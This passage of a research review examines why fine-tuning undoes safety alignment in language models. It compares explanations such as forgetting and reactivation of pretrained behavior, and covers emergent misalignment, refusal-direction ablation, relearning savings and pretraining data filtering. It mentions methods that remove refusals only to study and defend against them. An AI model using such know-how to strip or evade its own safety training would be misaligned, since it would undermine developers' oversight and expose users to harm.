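| Qwen2.5-7B | Middling gradients | 0.18 | 0.17 | 5.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Largest gradients | 0.51 | 0.14 | 15.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Random | 0.55 | 0.11 | 9.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Middling gradients | 0.68 | 0.06 | 4.9% |

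In both models, the versions closest to the base were also the least safe, as the strong claim predicts. But closeness to the base cannot be all that matters. The least safe Qwen and Llama models had similar attack success rates, even though the Qwen model was nearer to its base than to its aligned version and the Llama model was still much nearer to its aligned version.

The style of the training data is another possible explanation. Bach and colleagues found that the examples with the largest gradients tended to have short answers, which clash with an aligned model's wordy style. People wrote Dolly's answers and most of the text that base models learn from. Training on Dolly could therefore make a model write more like its base model, and the larger gradients could separately weaken its refusals.

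### A direction of return in the activations

Poppi and Lukas (2026) propose a geometric version of the strong claim in *A Gravitational Interpretation of Fine-Tuning Reversion*, in which a long early phase of training creates a dominant region of behavior and alignment moves the model only a short distance away from it. On this account, later fine-tuning updates, even on harmless data, have a component that points back toward that region.

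They define a reversion direction, $v_{\text{rev}}$, from the model's training history. It points from the later model toward a "witness" of the dominant region, a reference point they use because they cannot observe the region directly. They then measure the cosine of the angle between $v_{\text{rev}}$ and the drift in the model's activations during fine-tuning. In their main experiment, the cosine was 0.429 after one update and 0.647 by step 20. Squaring it gives the share of the drift's squared length that lies along $v_{\text{rev}}$, which rose from about 18% to 42%.

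All 24 of their measurements were above the 99th percentile for random directions. That threshold is low, because in a space of 4,096 dimensions it would be a cosine of only about 0.04. Activations also tend to vary much more along some directions than others, so two unrelated changes to a model can have a much larger cosine than random vectors do. The size of the cosines is more persuasive than the comparison with chance.

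The strongest evidence comes from an intervention in which Poppi and Lukas blocked movement along $v_{\text{rev}}$. The cosine after 100 steps was −0.211 instead of 0.648, and harmfulness fell from 19.0% to 8.5%, with little loss of performance on the task. So the movement back helps cause the loss of safety, whereas in Bach and colleagues' data it could be just a by-product.

But the negative cosine means that the model ended up moving away from the reference point, so the intervention did more than cancel the return, and some of the benefit may come from that extra movement. Blocking such a large part of the drift might also help whatever its direction, so the key comparison is blocking an equally large part in another direction. Poppi and Lukas limit their claim to early reversion in their own setup, and do not say that $v_{\text{rev}}$ is the only direction that matters for safety.

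### Geometry, reactivation or both

A model's activations can revert without its weights reverting, because different weights can produce the same activations. The return of the activations is therefore consistent with the AsFT experiments, in which harmful updates were almost perpendicular to the alignment update. Suppose an activation is the sum of two weights, $h=w_1+w_2$. The base model has weights (1, 0), so $h=1$. Alignment changes them to (0, 0), so $h=0$. If fine-tuning then changes them to (0, 1), this update is perpendicular to the alignment update and leaves the weights further from the base weights than before, but $h$ is 1 again.

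However, this example could be explained without a pull toward the past. The fine-tuning data might favor a high value of $h$, which the base model happened to have. The same explanation applies to a real model if its base model already wrote in the way the fine-tuning data favor. The strong claim requires evidence that the activations return to their earlier values even when the data favor neither the old behavior nor the new.

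Geometry and reactivation can also describe different aspects of one process. *A loss curvature account of fine-tuning fragility* (2026) fine-tuned Pythia-70M, a language model with 70 million weights, and then continued training it on pretraining data. At each step, it split the change in the fine-tuning loss into a part that depends on slope and a part that depends on curvature. The curvature part became more important as the share of fine-tuning data in the original mixture increased. Training on pretraining data directly reinforces the old behavior, so its return is expected, and the curvature helps determine how quickly the newer behavior disappears.

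Emergent misalignment might also have a geometric explanation that doesn't involve personas. *Local Edits, Global Spillover*, by Awasthi, Gupta and colleagues, proposes a geometric framework for why fine-tuning on a few examples changes unrelated behavior, and includes emergent misalignment as an example. But a character learned in pretraining would explain why the new behavior so often resembles a villain's, which a general tendency for changes to spread would not explain by itself.

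Poppi and Lukas's hypothesis combines the two explanations by proposing that the model's history shapes the geometry. One could test the historical part by pretraining two models differently, then giving them the same alignment and the same harmless fine-tuning. If history sets the direction of drift, each model should move toward its own earlier behavior. If both drift the same way, the fine-tuning data are the likelier cause.

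## Reversal and retraining experiments that tell the explanations apart

A higher attack success rate fits all four explanations, so the table lists five other observations and what the simplest form of each explanation predicts for them. Cells in a row that share a letter contain much the same prediction, so that observation cannot separate those explanations.

| Observation | Short distance | Safety landscape | Forgetting | Reactivation |
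|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direction in which the weights move | Toward the base weights | Into steep directions, wherever they lead (A) | Wherever the new data push them (A) | Any direction that restores the old activations (A) |
| Whether outputs come to resemble the base model's | Yes (A) | Only if the new data favor it (B) | Only if the new data favor it (B) | Yes, whatever the data (A) |
| Effect of a random change of equal size | About as harmful as fine-tuning | Almost none (A) | Almost none (A) | Almost none (A) |
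| Whether a misaligned model is as easily reversed | Yes, if it has moved no further (A) | Yes, if its new behavior is as sharply curved (A) | Yes (A) | Yes, but only as far as the base model's behavior |
| Whether lost safety returns faster than the model first learned it | No, if the weights are back where they started (A) | Yes, since a short step back is enough (B) | Yes, if forgetting was partial (B) | No, if the pretrained state is back (A) |

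The reactivation column describes the strong version of that account, because the weak version, in which pretrained behavior merely survives alignment, predicts little here.

Two rows of the table already count against the short-distance explanation. Chen and colleagues' Qwen model kept refusing after random weight changes thousands of times larger than the harmful fine-tuning update that stopped it refusing, and harmful updates are almost perpendicular to the alignment update. The landscape and forgetting columns have the same letters in every row, perhaps because ordinary forgetting happens through movement in steep directions. The most useful observations are therefore those that distinguish both explanations from reactivation: whether outputs come to resemble the base model's, where reversal stops, and how fast safety returns.

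### An alignment score and two forces

Huang, Chen and Dong (2026) studied reversal and relearning together in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*. They define a model's alignment score, $S$, as the probability that its answer belongs to a chosen set, averaged over prompts. They estimate $S$ by having a judge model label a sample of answers and taking the share that belongs to the set. The set can consist of safe answers, positive film reviews or malicious advice. If it consists of malicious advice, a high score means the model is misaligned.

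They then calculate how one small training step changes $S$. The formula is simplest for a model that answers with a single token and in which raising the score of one token leaves the others alone. Let $a_i$ be the probability of answer $i$ when the model's answer is in the set, $b_i$ its probability when the answer is outside the set, and $p_i$ the share of training examples with that answer. With learning rate $\eta$,

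$$\Delta S\approx\eta\,S(1-S)\Big[\sum_i (a_i-b_i)\,p_i\;-\;S\sum_i a_i^2\;+\;(1-S)\sum_i b_i^2\Big]$$

The sum containing $p_i$ is the driving force, which comes from the training data. It is positive when the data resemble the model's own answers in the set more than its answers outside it. The other two terms are the rebound force, which depends only on the model's current outputs. Each sum of squares measures narrowness. It is 1 if the model always gives the same answer and 0.1 if it chooses evenly among ten.

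Suppose a model is safe 90% of the time and spreads its harmful answers evenly over ten possibilities. The rebound force is −0.89 if the model always refuses in the same words, but only −0.08 if it spreads its refusals evenly over ten wordings. Training on harmful answers like the model's own adds a driving force of −0.1 in both cases, so safety initially falls 5.5 times as fast with the fixed refusal. This is because each training step lowers an answer's score in proportion to the probability the model gave it. When the refusals are spread over ten wordings, each one's score falls only a tenth as much as the fixed refusal's.

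The general formula adds up these effects over all the tokens of an answer, weighted by a kernel that measures how much training on one text changes the model's predictions for another. Huang and colleagues assume that the relative structure of this kernel stays about the same during fine-tuning.

"Force" is a slightly misleading word, because the rebound force does not act on its own. The gradient is the difference between the training data and the model's predictions, and the formula splits it into those two parts. If the data exactly matched the model's outputs, the parts would cancel and the model would not change.

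The formula also has no term for the base model. The rebound force is zero where $S\sum a_i^2$ equals $(1-S)\sum b_i^2$. If answers inside and outside the set are equally narrow, the force is zero at a score of 50%, whether the base model scored 10% or 90%. So the formula can explain quick reversal without any memory of pretraining, which removes one reason to believe the strong reactivation account.

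Huang and colleagues conclude that strongly aligned and strongly misaligned states are both easier to reverse. The simplified formula does not quite support this, because the factor $S(1-S)$ is nearly zero at both extremes. For example, if a model with one safe and one unsafe answer is trained only on the unsafe one, its score initially changes by $-2\eta S^2(1-S)$ per step. This is about $-0.02\eta$ at 99% safety and $-0.16\eta$ at 90%, so in this example the more thoroughly aligned model starts to lose its safety more slowly.

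### Reversing aligned and misaligned models

Huang and colleagues used the base versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-8B so that the developers' earlier alignment would not interfere. They gave each model a short warm-up on Alpaca so that it could follow instructions. They left Qwen out of the safety tests because its base version already behaved safely. In the main experiments, each later stage of training used 8,192 examples, and they repeated every run with three random seeds.

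The two-stage design trains a model toward one behavior and then toward its opposite. The safety experiment used safe answers written by Qwen3-8B, then unsafe answers to the same kind of request. The emergent misalignment experiment used incorrect or harmful advice, then correct advice. In both experiments, the score quickly returned to its starting level, however long the first stage had lasted. A few steps on correct advice removed most of the misalignment. Wang and colleagues had similarly found that a small number of correct answers, even on a different subject, suppressed misalignment in a model trained on insecure code.

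This counts against the idea that aligned weights are unusually fragile, since misaligned ones were fragile too. It also fits poorly with the short-distance explanation, because a longer first stage should move the weights further and make the return longer, unless the later steps hardly moved them.

The reversal of misalignment does not count against reactivation, because it may itself be a return to earlier behavior. Before the first stage, the models presumably gave few malicious answers, so training on correct advice restored that behavior. In both experiments, the second dataset trained the model toward its starting behavior, so either the data or a tendency to revert could explain the results. The Alpaca warm-up also partly shaped that starting behavior, so a return to it is not strictly a return to pretraining.

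A test in which the new data push the model past its starting point would be more informative. Huang and colleagues ran such a test with film reviews, training models on positive reviews and then negative ones, and also in the opposite order. A base model can presumably write both kinds, so its score should lie between the two. If pretraining pulls the model back toward its original behavior, the score should change quickly until it reaches the original level and then more slowly. If the data alone are responsible, there should be no such slowdown at that level. Huang and colleagues report a rapid return to the original level in both orders, but they don't analyze what happens beyond it.

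Reversal may be fast partly because the safe and unsafe answers differ in form. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on risky, then safe, then risky financial advice, and also in the order safe, risky, safe. At first the misaligned model seemed to recover after 40 safe examples, and it then stayed aligned through another round of risky advice. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers matched the lengths, the rapid recovery largely disappeared, and they could misalign the realigned model again. Huang and colleagues' safe and unsafe answers came from different writers, so differences in form could also explain some of the speed in their safety experiment.

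Other studies suggest that reversal is not always symmetrical. In *The Art of (Mis)alignment*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four aligned models to answer harmful requests, then tried to realign two of them. Thirteen examples seriously damaged Llama 3.1, while Gemma 2 resisted all but one of six training methods. Realignment usually restored only part of the lost safety, often at some cost in general ability. The researchers used a different dataset for realignment, and the results varied with that choice. The study therefore shows that "as easily reversed" depends on having equally suitable data for both directions, but it does not show that misaligned weights are harder to move.

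Safety training might also remove misbehavior quickly through interference, as in ordinary forgetting, without any help from pretraining. *Learning and Forgetting Unsafe Examples in Large Language Models* (2023) fine-tuned models on a mixture of unsafe examples and ordinary tasks, then gave them safety training. The models forgot all of the mixture to some extent, but those larger than GPT-2 medium forgot the unsafe examples most. The paper's explanation is that safe answers directly contradict unsafe ones and have little to do with the other tasks.

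### Narrow safety training

Huang and colleagues tested the prediction about narrowness with four safety datasets built from the same harmful requests. The narrowest paired every request with the same refusal. Another used ten stock refusals, a third used safe answers that Qwen3-8B wrote for each request, and the fourth used versions of those answers rewritten in ten styles, from technical to poetic. After training a model on one of these datasets, they fine-tuned it on either harmful answers or Alpaca.

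Models trained on narrower data reached a lower safety score in the first stage. They then lost safety faster in both kinds of later fine-tuning, even when the researchers compared models at the same score.

The amount of data alone does not easily explain this result. In Ji and colleagues' elasticity theorem, the relative speed of loss depends on how much larger the pretraining dataset is than the alignment dataset. Here every version used the same requests and the same base model, yet the speed differed. The content of the safety data must matter too, although longer answers contain more tokens, so the four datasets were not the same size by that measure. Length could even be the cause, since a model learns more from a detailed answer than from a one-line apology.

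The result is consistent with both the forgetting and safety-landscape explanations. A uniform refusal may depend on fewer directions in the weights, or a single shift may be enough to override it. The result also agrees with the earlier evidence that models retain request-specific safe answers better than fixed refusals.

The Alpaca comparison is confounded because every model had already trained on Alpaca in the warm-up. Huang and colleagues chose Alpaca as data unrelated to safety, so that the driving force would be small and the rebound force easier to see. But further training on it also reinforced behavior from just before the safety stage, which made it a partial return to earlier data. A harmless dataset that the models had never seen would be a better test. The two parts of the gradient are also hard to isolate this way because they nearly cancel on any text the model already predicts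 well.

### Faster relearning from the same score

Relearning can reveal traces of earlier training that a safety score misses. *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning* (2026) traces the idea to classical memory research, where "savings" means that a learner reacquires something faster after apparently forgetting it. If a model first needs 200 steps to reach a given safety score and later needs only 50 to regain it, the savings are 75%:

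$$\text{savings}=1-\frac{T_{\text{again}}}{T_{\text{first}}}$$

Huang and colleagues added a third stage in which they repeated the training from the first. A model that starts this stage with more of its safety intact will reach the target sooner, so they first trained in the opposite direction until the score was back at its original level, to within half a percentage point for safety and sentiment and 3 points for misalignment. To find when to stop, they checked the score every 128 steps at first and then every step.

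Starting from these matched scores, models with a longer first stage relearned faster. Huang and colleagues found this for safety, emergent misalignment and film reviews, and call it the rehearsal priming effect. The effect also applies to bad behavior. A model that had been misaligned and then corrected became misaligned again within a few steps.

They also checked for a trace directly by measuring how much probability Gemma-2-2B gave, at the matched scores, to the answers from its first stage of training. The table shows the average log-probability per token over the three seeds. Values closer to zero mean a higher probability.

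| First-stage data | Base model | 128 steps | 256 steps | 512 steps | 1,024 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe answers | −1.380 | −1.148 | −1.106 | −1.072 | −1.044 |
| Positive reviews | −2.990 | −2.882 | −2.875 | −2.869 | −2.863 |
| Negative reviews | −3.037 | −2.919 | −2.914 | −2.909 | −2.902 |
| Misaligned advice | −2.326 | −2.164 | −2.188 | −2.100 | −2.143 |

For safe answers, the typical probability per token was 25% in the base model and 35% after 1,024 steps of safety training and then its reversal. So a model can behave as safely as it originally did without having returned to its original state. This is evidence against both a complete return to pretraining and a complete reversal of the weights. Huang and colleagues make the more modest point that the remaining difference is compatible with elasticity, but a pull toward pretraining does not explain it.

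Part of the trace may come from the reversal. Training on negative reviews also teaches a model how reviews are written, which should make positive reviews easier to predict. In the table, 85% of the rise for positive reviews had already occurred after the shortest first stage. The additional rise after longer first stages is better evidence of memory, unless those models also needed a longer reversal to return to the original score. Testing a model trained only on the reversal stage would show how much of the rise comes from the reversal.

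The researchers could not measure the forces in a large model, so they describe their results as consistent with the theory, not as a direct test of it. The theory covers supervised fine-tuning on limited data with a relatively stable kernel. It does not yet extend to reinforcement learning or preference training, and the researchers do not know whether it holds at industrial scale. They also write that the stable-kernel assumption fails for pretraining, so the theory cannot describe how pretraining might have created a lasting pull.

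### The right comparison for relearning

Several earlier results look like savings but lack a comparison with a model that never had safety training. Ung and colleagues found major gains on all their safety tasks after retraining on 5% of the original safety data, or about 113 examples. Guo and colleagues restored refusals with a few safety examples, and Zheng and colleagues did so with ten.

Guo and colleagues also halved the attack success rate without any training, by starting each answer with a fixed refusal phrase. They take this as a sign that the model's safety knowledge remained intact. But Qi and colleagues found that the same trick makes base models refuse almost everything, so the trick can work without any surviving safety training.

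*Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning* notes that researchers have measured savings against different baselines, including the learner's own first attempt, other associations, and models never exposed to the material. The first attempt is a weak baseline here because a model fine-tuned on any conversations since then may have become better at learning from conversations in general.

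*Lost but not erased* (2026) uses a stronger comparison to look for traces of a forgotten language in speech models. As in international adoption, one model learns a first language and then switches to another. The researchers train this model and one that learned only the later language on the first language, and estimate how many steps each needs to reach a given accuracy. They also swap layers between the two to find which layers hold the first model's advantage. For refusals, the equivalent experiment would give the same fine-tuning to an aligned model and to a copy that had learned to follow instructions but never to refuse, then train both on the same refusals.

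In Zhang, Li and colleagues' experiments, several rounds of misalignment and realignment made both processes progressively harder and reduced general ability. This finding can be compatible with the priming effect because the two studies measured different things. Huang and colleagues measured how quickly a model relearned from a matched score after a single reversal, using the same data again. Zhang, Li and colleagues measured how far each new round could move a model that earlier rounds might have damaged. A trace of earlier training can help a model at first, while repeated training gradually makes it less able to learn.

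### How long a trace lasts

Savings should disappear once further training has erased the underlying structure. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured when that happens. They pretrained a small transformer on an artificial language whose grammar has four levels of rules, from pairs of symbols up to whole sequences. They then fine-tuned it on text that used only half of the rules. The model's use of the omitted rules fell quickly from about half the time to almost never.

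However, when a deleted rule appeared earlier in a sequence, the model still interpreted it correctly and used it to predict what came next. This ability declined only after orders of magnitude more training.

The model seems to stop using the deleted rules because the fine-tuning data push its weights consistently against them, and to stop understanding the rules because random variation between batches also moves the weights. The consistent movement grows in proportion to the learning rate times the number of steps. The random movements partly cancel, so their total grows only with the learning rate times the square root of the number of steps. If the learning rate is tripled, the model should therefore stop using the rules in a third as many steps and stop understanding them in a ninth as many. The measurements at three learning rates fit both predictions.

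Luo and colleagues retrained the fine-tuned model on the full grammar. When the model had stopped using the rules but still understood them, it relearned the three higher levels of rules much faster than a new model learned them. After the longest fine-tuning, it relearned only the highest level faster than a new model, and the other levels more slowly. The lowest level was always slower to relearn, because a new model learns it in very few steps, while the fine-tuned model first has to undo its suppression. These relearning results come from a single seed.

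That exception matters for refusals, which are also very easy to learn. A model might retain all the internal structure behind its refusals and still show no savings, because a model without that structure learns refusals just as fast. Measuring savings can therefore provide evidence that the structure survived, but not that it was erased.

Luo and colleagues found the same order of events in a model pretrained on English and French and then fine-tuned only on English. The model stopped writing French well before step 100 and began to lose its internal representation of French only after that. It recovered French at once when they brought the language back before this loss, but much more slowly when they did so afterward. Results were similar for English and Turkish.

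If alignment works like this restricted fine-tuning, harmful behavior would remain in the model long after it stopped appearing, as in the weak reactivation account. The same would be true of refusals that disappear during later fine-tuning. But the deleted rules did not return by themselves while training continued, so these experiments do not support a general pull toward pretrained behavior. They were not designed to test for one, because the fine-tuning data worked against the old rules throughout.

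### Perpendicular weights and returning activations

Two findings about the direction of fine-tuning seem to conflict. AsFT found that harmful updates are almost perpendicular to the alignment update, but other researchers found that activations move back toward those of the base model.

*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (Giordani, 2025) gives an example of the second finding. It compared three versions of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B: the base model, the aligned model, and the aligned model after fine-tuning on insecure code. It defined an alignment direction in each layer as the average difference between the aligned and base models' activations on insecure code. In the early layers, the fine-tuned model's position along this direction was close to the aligned model's, but in deeper layers it moved gradually toward the base model's. The fine-tuned and base models also assigned similar probabilities to a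 harmful answer, while the aligned model assigned it a very low probability.

The conflict disappears if only a small part of the alignment update controls the activations in question. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the base weights are 26 units away from the aligned weights, and harmful fine-tuning moved the model by 0.071. Suppose the activations depend on the weights in just one direction, and that alignment moved the weights by 0.071 in that direction while the rest of the update taught the model other things. Harmful fine-tuning could then reverse the entire change in activations by moving the weights 0.071 the other way. The cosine between the two updates would be −0.071/26, or about −0.003, so they would look perpendicular when measured over all the weights.

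So we should expect a near-zero cosine when alignment teaches a model much more than refusals. A reversal would still require a negative cosine, though, and Yang and colleagues' average for Llama 2 was slightly positive. Fine-tuning may have restored that model's activations through different weights, or it may not have restored them at all. No one seems to have measured both weights and activations in the same fine-tuning run.

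The alignment update may also be a poor guide to safety. *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline* (2026) found that preference training produced an update with the same shape and directions when half of the preferences were reversed. This suggests that much of what the paper measured comes from fine-tuning in general and not from what the model learned. If so, a comparison with the alignment update would reveal little about refusals in particular.

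It may be more useful to ask how an update affects a direction known to control refusals. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026) identified such a direction in the activations of aligned models. Removing it cut the refusal rate from at least 92% to between 2% and 6%, while removing a random direction had no effect. Fine-tuning on a few examples changed the weights 2.1 to 2.5 times as much along this direction as along a random one. The difference is modest, but it involves a direction that affects refusals. Adding the direction back brought the best Llama version to a refusal rate of only 37%, so losing the direction was not the whole problem.

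The new data could also explain Giordani's result without any pull from pretraining. He measured activations on insecure code, which the fine-tuned model had just learned to write and the base model had never learned to avoid. Both models are more likely to produce such code than the aligned model is, and that could make their activations similar. The fine-tuned model's position along one line also doesn't show how far it moved in other directions. According to *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026), which allows for both explanations, forgetting may weaken safety training, and the resulting behavior sometimes resembles patterns from pretraining.

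### Wider basins and faster rebound

Findings on model size also appear to conflict. Chen and colleagues found that larger models tolerate more random noise in their weights, but in Ji and colleagues' experiments, larger models lost newly trained behavior faster when later trained on opposing data.

Both can be true because the effects of random noise in different weights mostly cancel, while the effects of a training step add up. Suppose a model has $n$ weights, and changing any one of them by a small amount changes its safety score by $c$ times that amount. Random noise of size $\sigma$ in every weight changes the score by about $\sigma c\sqrt n$. A training step that moves every weight by $\eta$ in the direction that lowers the score changes it by $\eta c n$. Now suppose the model has 16 times as many weights, each with an eighth of the influence. Noise of the same size has half the effect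 ($\sqrt{16}/8$), but the training step has twice the effect (16/8). The larger model therefore has a wider basin but still changes faster when training moves its weights in a consistent direction.

The numbers are invented, but it is realistic to assume that every weight moves by a similar amount. Adam, a common training method, scales each weight's step so that its size depends mostly on the learning rate. Chen and colleagues' results are consistent with this, since the worst-case directions stayed sharp even as the basins grew wider.

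Ji and colleagues' result may therefore reflect faster learning in larger models rather than a stronger pull toward pretraining. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found that emergent misalignment was also more severe in larger models (correlation 0.67). Only 2 of the paper's 12 open models became misaligned consistently, both from families with over 200 billion weights. In most cases the models had learned the intended task before they became misaligned, so stopping training earlier avoided the problem. Strong generalization from the new data and a return to pretraining would explain this equally well.

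To separate a pull toward pretraining from faster learning in larger models, one could fine-tune models of several sizes on data that oppose their safety training and, separately, on harmless data. A pull toward pretraining should make larger models lose safety faster on both kinds of data. If larger models only learn faster, the difference between sizes should be large on the opposing data and small or absent on the harmless data. Sabbaghi and colleagues' results on math data favor faster learning.

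### An experiment with changes of equal length

A more decisive experiment would start from one aligned model, change its weights by the same distance in several ways, and compare the results. The researchers should align the base model themselves so that they can also teach it two other habits, each with as many examples as they use for refusals. The first habit is answering every cooking question with a fixed apology, as suggested earlier, and the second is giving the same apology in response to made-up code words.

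A base model already tends strongly to answer cooking questions, so training it to apologize instead has to suppress pretrained behavior, just as training it to refuse does. It has no settled response to made-up words, so the code-word habit doesn't have to suppress one. If fine-tuning restores pretrained behavior, refusals and the cooking apology should disappear before the code-word habit. Ordinary forgetting should weaken all three at about the same rate, provided that the new data are equally unrelated to all of them.

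The researchers would then fine-tune the model on harmless data and record how far the weights in each layer moved. From the original aligned weights, they would construct two more models:

- In the random version, each layer moves by the same distance in a random direction. Peng and colleagues scaled random changes to the length of each layer's weight vector, but here the fine-tuning change sets the length.
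- In the base-directed version, each layer moves by the same distance straight toward the base weights.

Researchers should repeat the comparison at several multiples of the distance that fine-tuning moves the weights. When Chen and colleagues fine-tuned their Qwen model on Alpaca, the weights moved only 12% as far as they would have to move to reach the base model. Moving the weights that short distance toward the base model might have no effect, even if moving them all the way removed all refusals.

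For each model, the researchers would measure the probability of refusing, the number of refusals, the other two habits, the coherence of the text, and the KL divergence from both the base and aligned models' outputs. They should run the fine-tuning twice, once with answers in the style of ordinary web text and once with answers in a style unlike that of either model. Otherwise, a model could come to resemble its base simply because the new data resemble the base model's outputs.

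| Explanation | Changes that remove refusals | Order in which habits disappear | Resemblance to the base model's outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short distance | All three | All together | Greatest after the base-directed change |
| Safety landscape | Fine-tuning | Those with the steepest directions first | Depends on the new data |
| Forgetting | Fine-tuning | All together | Depends on the new data |
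| Reactivation | Fine-tuning, and a long enough base-directed change | Refusals and the cooking habit before the code-word habit | Increases with either style of data |

No published study appears to have combined these comparisons, but several have carried out parts of them. Chen and colleagues measured random noise, the distance to the base model and several fine-tuning runs in one model, but the weight changes differed greatly in size. Guo and colleagues compared refusals with another skill by training a separate model on science questions. After fine-tuning on 100 benign examples, its accuracy fell by only about 10%, while the safety-trained models lost most of their refusals. But the skills were not well matched, because the model had probably learned much of the science in pretraining.

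*From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) tracked the weights throughout benign fine-tuning instead of comparing only the beginning and the end. The weights drifted steadily toward directions associated with unsafe behavior. This supports the idea that the direction of drift matters, but a dangerous direction need not lead back to the base model, so the result does not distinguish reactivation from the other explanations.

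*Panacea* (2025) reports that adding purely random noise to a model after harmful fine-tuning can restore refusals, but worsens performance on the new task. This suggests that the harmful change was more fragile than the alignment beneath it. If fine-tuning had instead returned the model to a broad region of pretrained behavior, random noise should have left it there. The worse task performance also fits a fragile change, since noise would disrupt everything the model had learned recently. But the noise may also just have made the model less capable.

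*Spectral Unforgetting* (2026) splits a fine-tuning update into a few strong directions and a remainder that looks like noise, then removes the remainder. On the StrongREJECT test, this recovered most of the safety lost in benign fine-tuning, without using any safety data. The result seems at first to show that random changes do cause harm. In one model that had instead become too cautious, the same method reduced refusals of harmless requests.

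A remainder that looks like noise can still consistently reduce refusals, and it often accounts for most of an update's length. Removing it brings the model much closer to its aligned weights, which should help restore refusals under every explanation. The missing control is to replace the remainder with random numbers of the same total length. If the model still refused, that would mean the remainder's direction had caused the damage. If refusals disappeared again, random changes of that size would be more harmful than the basin experiments suggest.

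## Models that never learned the harmful content

Developers can filter a particular kind of harmful content out of a model's pretraining text. If fine-tuning works by reactivating that content, the filtered model has nothing to reactivate and should turn harmful more slowly than an ordinary one. If it turns harmful just as fast, the change doesn't require stored content, and the shape of the loss landscape or ordinary forgetting would be enough to explain it. Siddiqui and colleagues used the same logic when they compared unlearned image classifiers with one that had never been trained on the forget set.

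This test is limited because filtering the training data can remove insults or instructions for fraud, but not a base model's general tendency to go along with whatever text it is given. If alignment mainly suppresses that tendency, a filtered model may lose its refusals as fast as an unfiltered one. A fast loss would therefore count against the idea that fine-tuning brings back harmful content, but not against the idea that it reactivates something more general, such as this tendency.

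### Missing facts return slowly

The largest experiments kept knowledge out of models by filtering their training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens, with and without documents about areas of biology that could be misused. The filter removed 8.4% of the documents in the main pretraining stage. On multiple-choice questions about these areas, the unfiltered model scored 43.2% and two filtered versions scored 34.7% and 33.9%, compared with 25% for guessing. Scores on unrelated tests hardly changed.

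The researchers then trained the models on the missing subject. The filtered models substantially resisted up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens of this training, whereas a few hundred steps or fewer had usually been enough to undo earlier safeguards added after pretraining. Training on Wikipedia articles quickly undid circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a trained model's internal processing of harmful text, but it didn't change the filtered models' scores on the subject. So unrelated training can bring back knowledge that a model has but suppresses, which fits the weak reactivation account.

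However, O'Brien and colleagues did not train these models to chat or to refuse, so the experiment measures how fast a model learns facts, not how fast it stops refusing.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, compared absent and suppressed knowledge more directly, using medicine as a harmless stand-in. They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights, filtering either whole medical documents or individual medical tokens from the training data. They also applied RMU, an unlearning method, to unfiltered models. They then fine-tuned every model on medical text until it predicted that text as well as the unfiltered model.

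At the largest size, the model trained without medical documents needed 1.5 times as many tokens to recover medical performance as the RMU model. The model trained with every detected medical token replaced by a placeholder needed 13 times as many. The RMU model started with a much higher loss on medical text than the filtered models, but its loss fell steeply almost at once. A model's initial performance on a subject is therefore a poor guide to how much training it needs to recover. Document filtering would have missed medical passages inside other documents, which may explain its small advantage.

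Filtering may stop making a difference once a model trains on the missing data. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) studied models with 3 billion weights that learn from protein sequences instead of text. Before fine-tuning, the model trained without viral proteins had a rank correlation on viral tests 0.116 lower than the unfiltered model's. After both were fine-tuned on a mixture of viral and other data, the gap was 0.063. A filtered model that had first trained on the withheld sequences had no measurable gap.

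### Why a style takes fewer examples than a body of facts

Suppose a model has to answer 1,000 four-choice questions about unrelated facts, and knows none of them. If ten training examples teach it ten of the facts, its expected score rises from 25% to 25.75%, because it still has to guess the other 990. If it instead has to answer 1,000 requests rudely, the ten examples all demonstrate the same change, which applies to every request.

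Pretraining on clean text also teaches the model most of what it needs to be rude, including grammar, the names of groups of people, and the words for contempt and disgust that appear in novels and news reports. Rathi and Radford make a similar point about classification. A model trained without medical text can recognize it because the tokens are unfamiliar, but a model trained without toxic text has still seen the words that toxic text uses in other contexts.

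The slow return of missing facts therefore does not show that a toxic style would also return slowly. A model has to learn the facts from the fine-tuning data, but it may be able to produce the style by recombining material it already knows. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering gives durable protection only against behavior that needs precise knowledge, not against "propensities" such as toxicity or a willingness to comply. Their filtered models could answer questions about the missing subject when the prompt included a passage containing the answer, so the models lacked the facts but could still use them when given them.

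Fulfilling many harmful requests takes both willingness to help and knowledge of the harmful content. After fine-tuning, a model trained on filtered data might agree to help but give useless instructions. How unsafe it looks then depends on whether the judge scores willingness or useful detail.

### Refusals after pretraining on safe text

Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) come closer to testing refusals in *Safety Pretraining*. They pretrained models with 1.7 billion weights on different versions of a web-based corpus, gave them the same kind of safety training, and then fine-tuned them on grade-school math. The table shows how often the models complied with harmful requests after this fine-tuning.

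| Pretraining data | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered text | 38.8% |
| Only the safest text | 43.8% |
| Safest text and rewritten unsafe text | 33.6% |
| The same, with refusals added | 25.1% |
| The same, with moral lessons added | 20.0% |

If harmless fine-tuning worked by reviving harmful text from pretraining, we would expect a model that had seen almost no unsafe text to remain much safer than the unfiltered model. In the second row, it ended up slightly less safe. The five-point difference may not mean much, since a repeat of the pretraining could change it, but there is no sign of a large benefit from filtering.

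Maini and colleagues conclude instead that post-training fails because it doesn't remove unsafe behavior learned in pretraining. Their result for the safest text doesn't fit that explanation well. They suggest that the model never learned how to respond to unsafe material. This is plausible, but it would mean that the weakness comes from what the model failed to learn. The gains from adding refusals and moral lessons fit the forgetting account well, because these models learned to refuse earlier and from far more data.

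It is unclear how often attacks succeeded on each model before fine-tuning. The researchers describe the success rate after safety training as near zero, but they also write that math fine-tuning nearly quadrupled the standard model's rate, which implies that it started at about 10%. The table compares only the final rates, so the model trained on the safest text could have started with weaker refusals.

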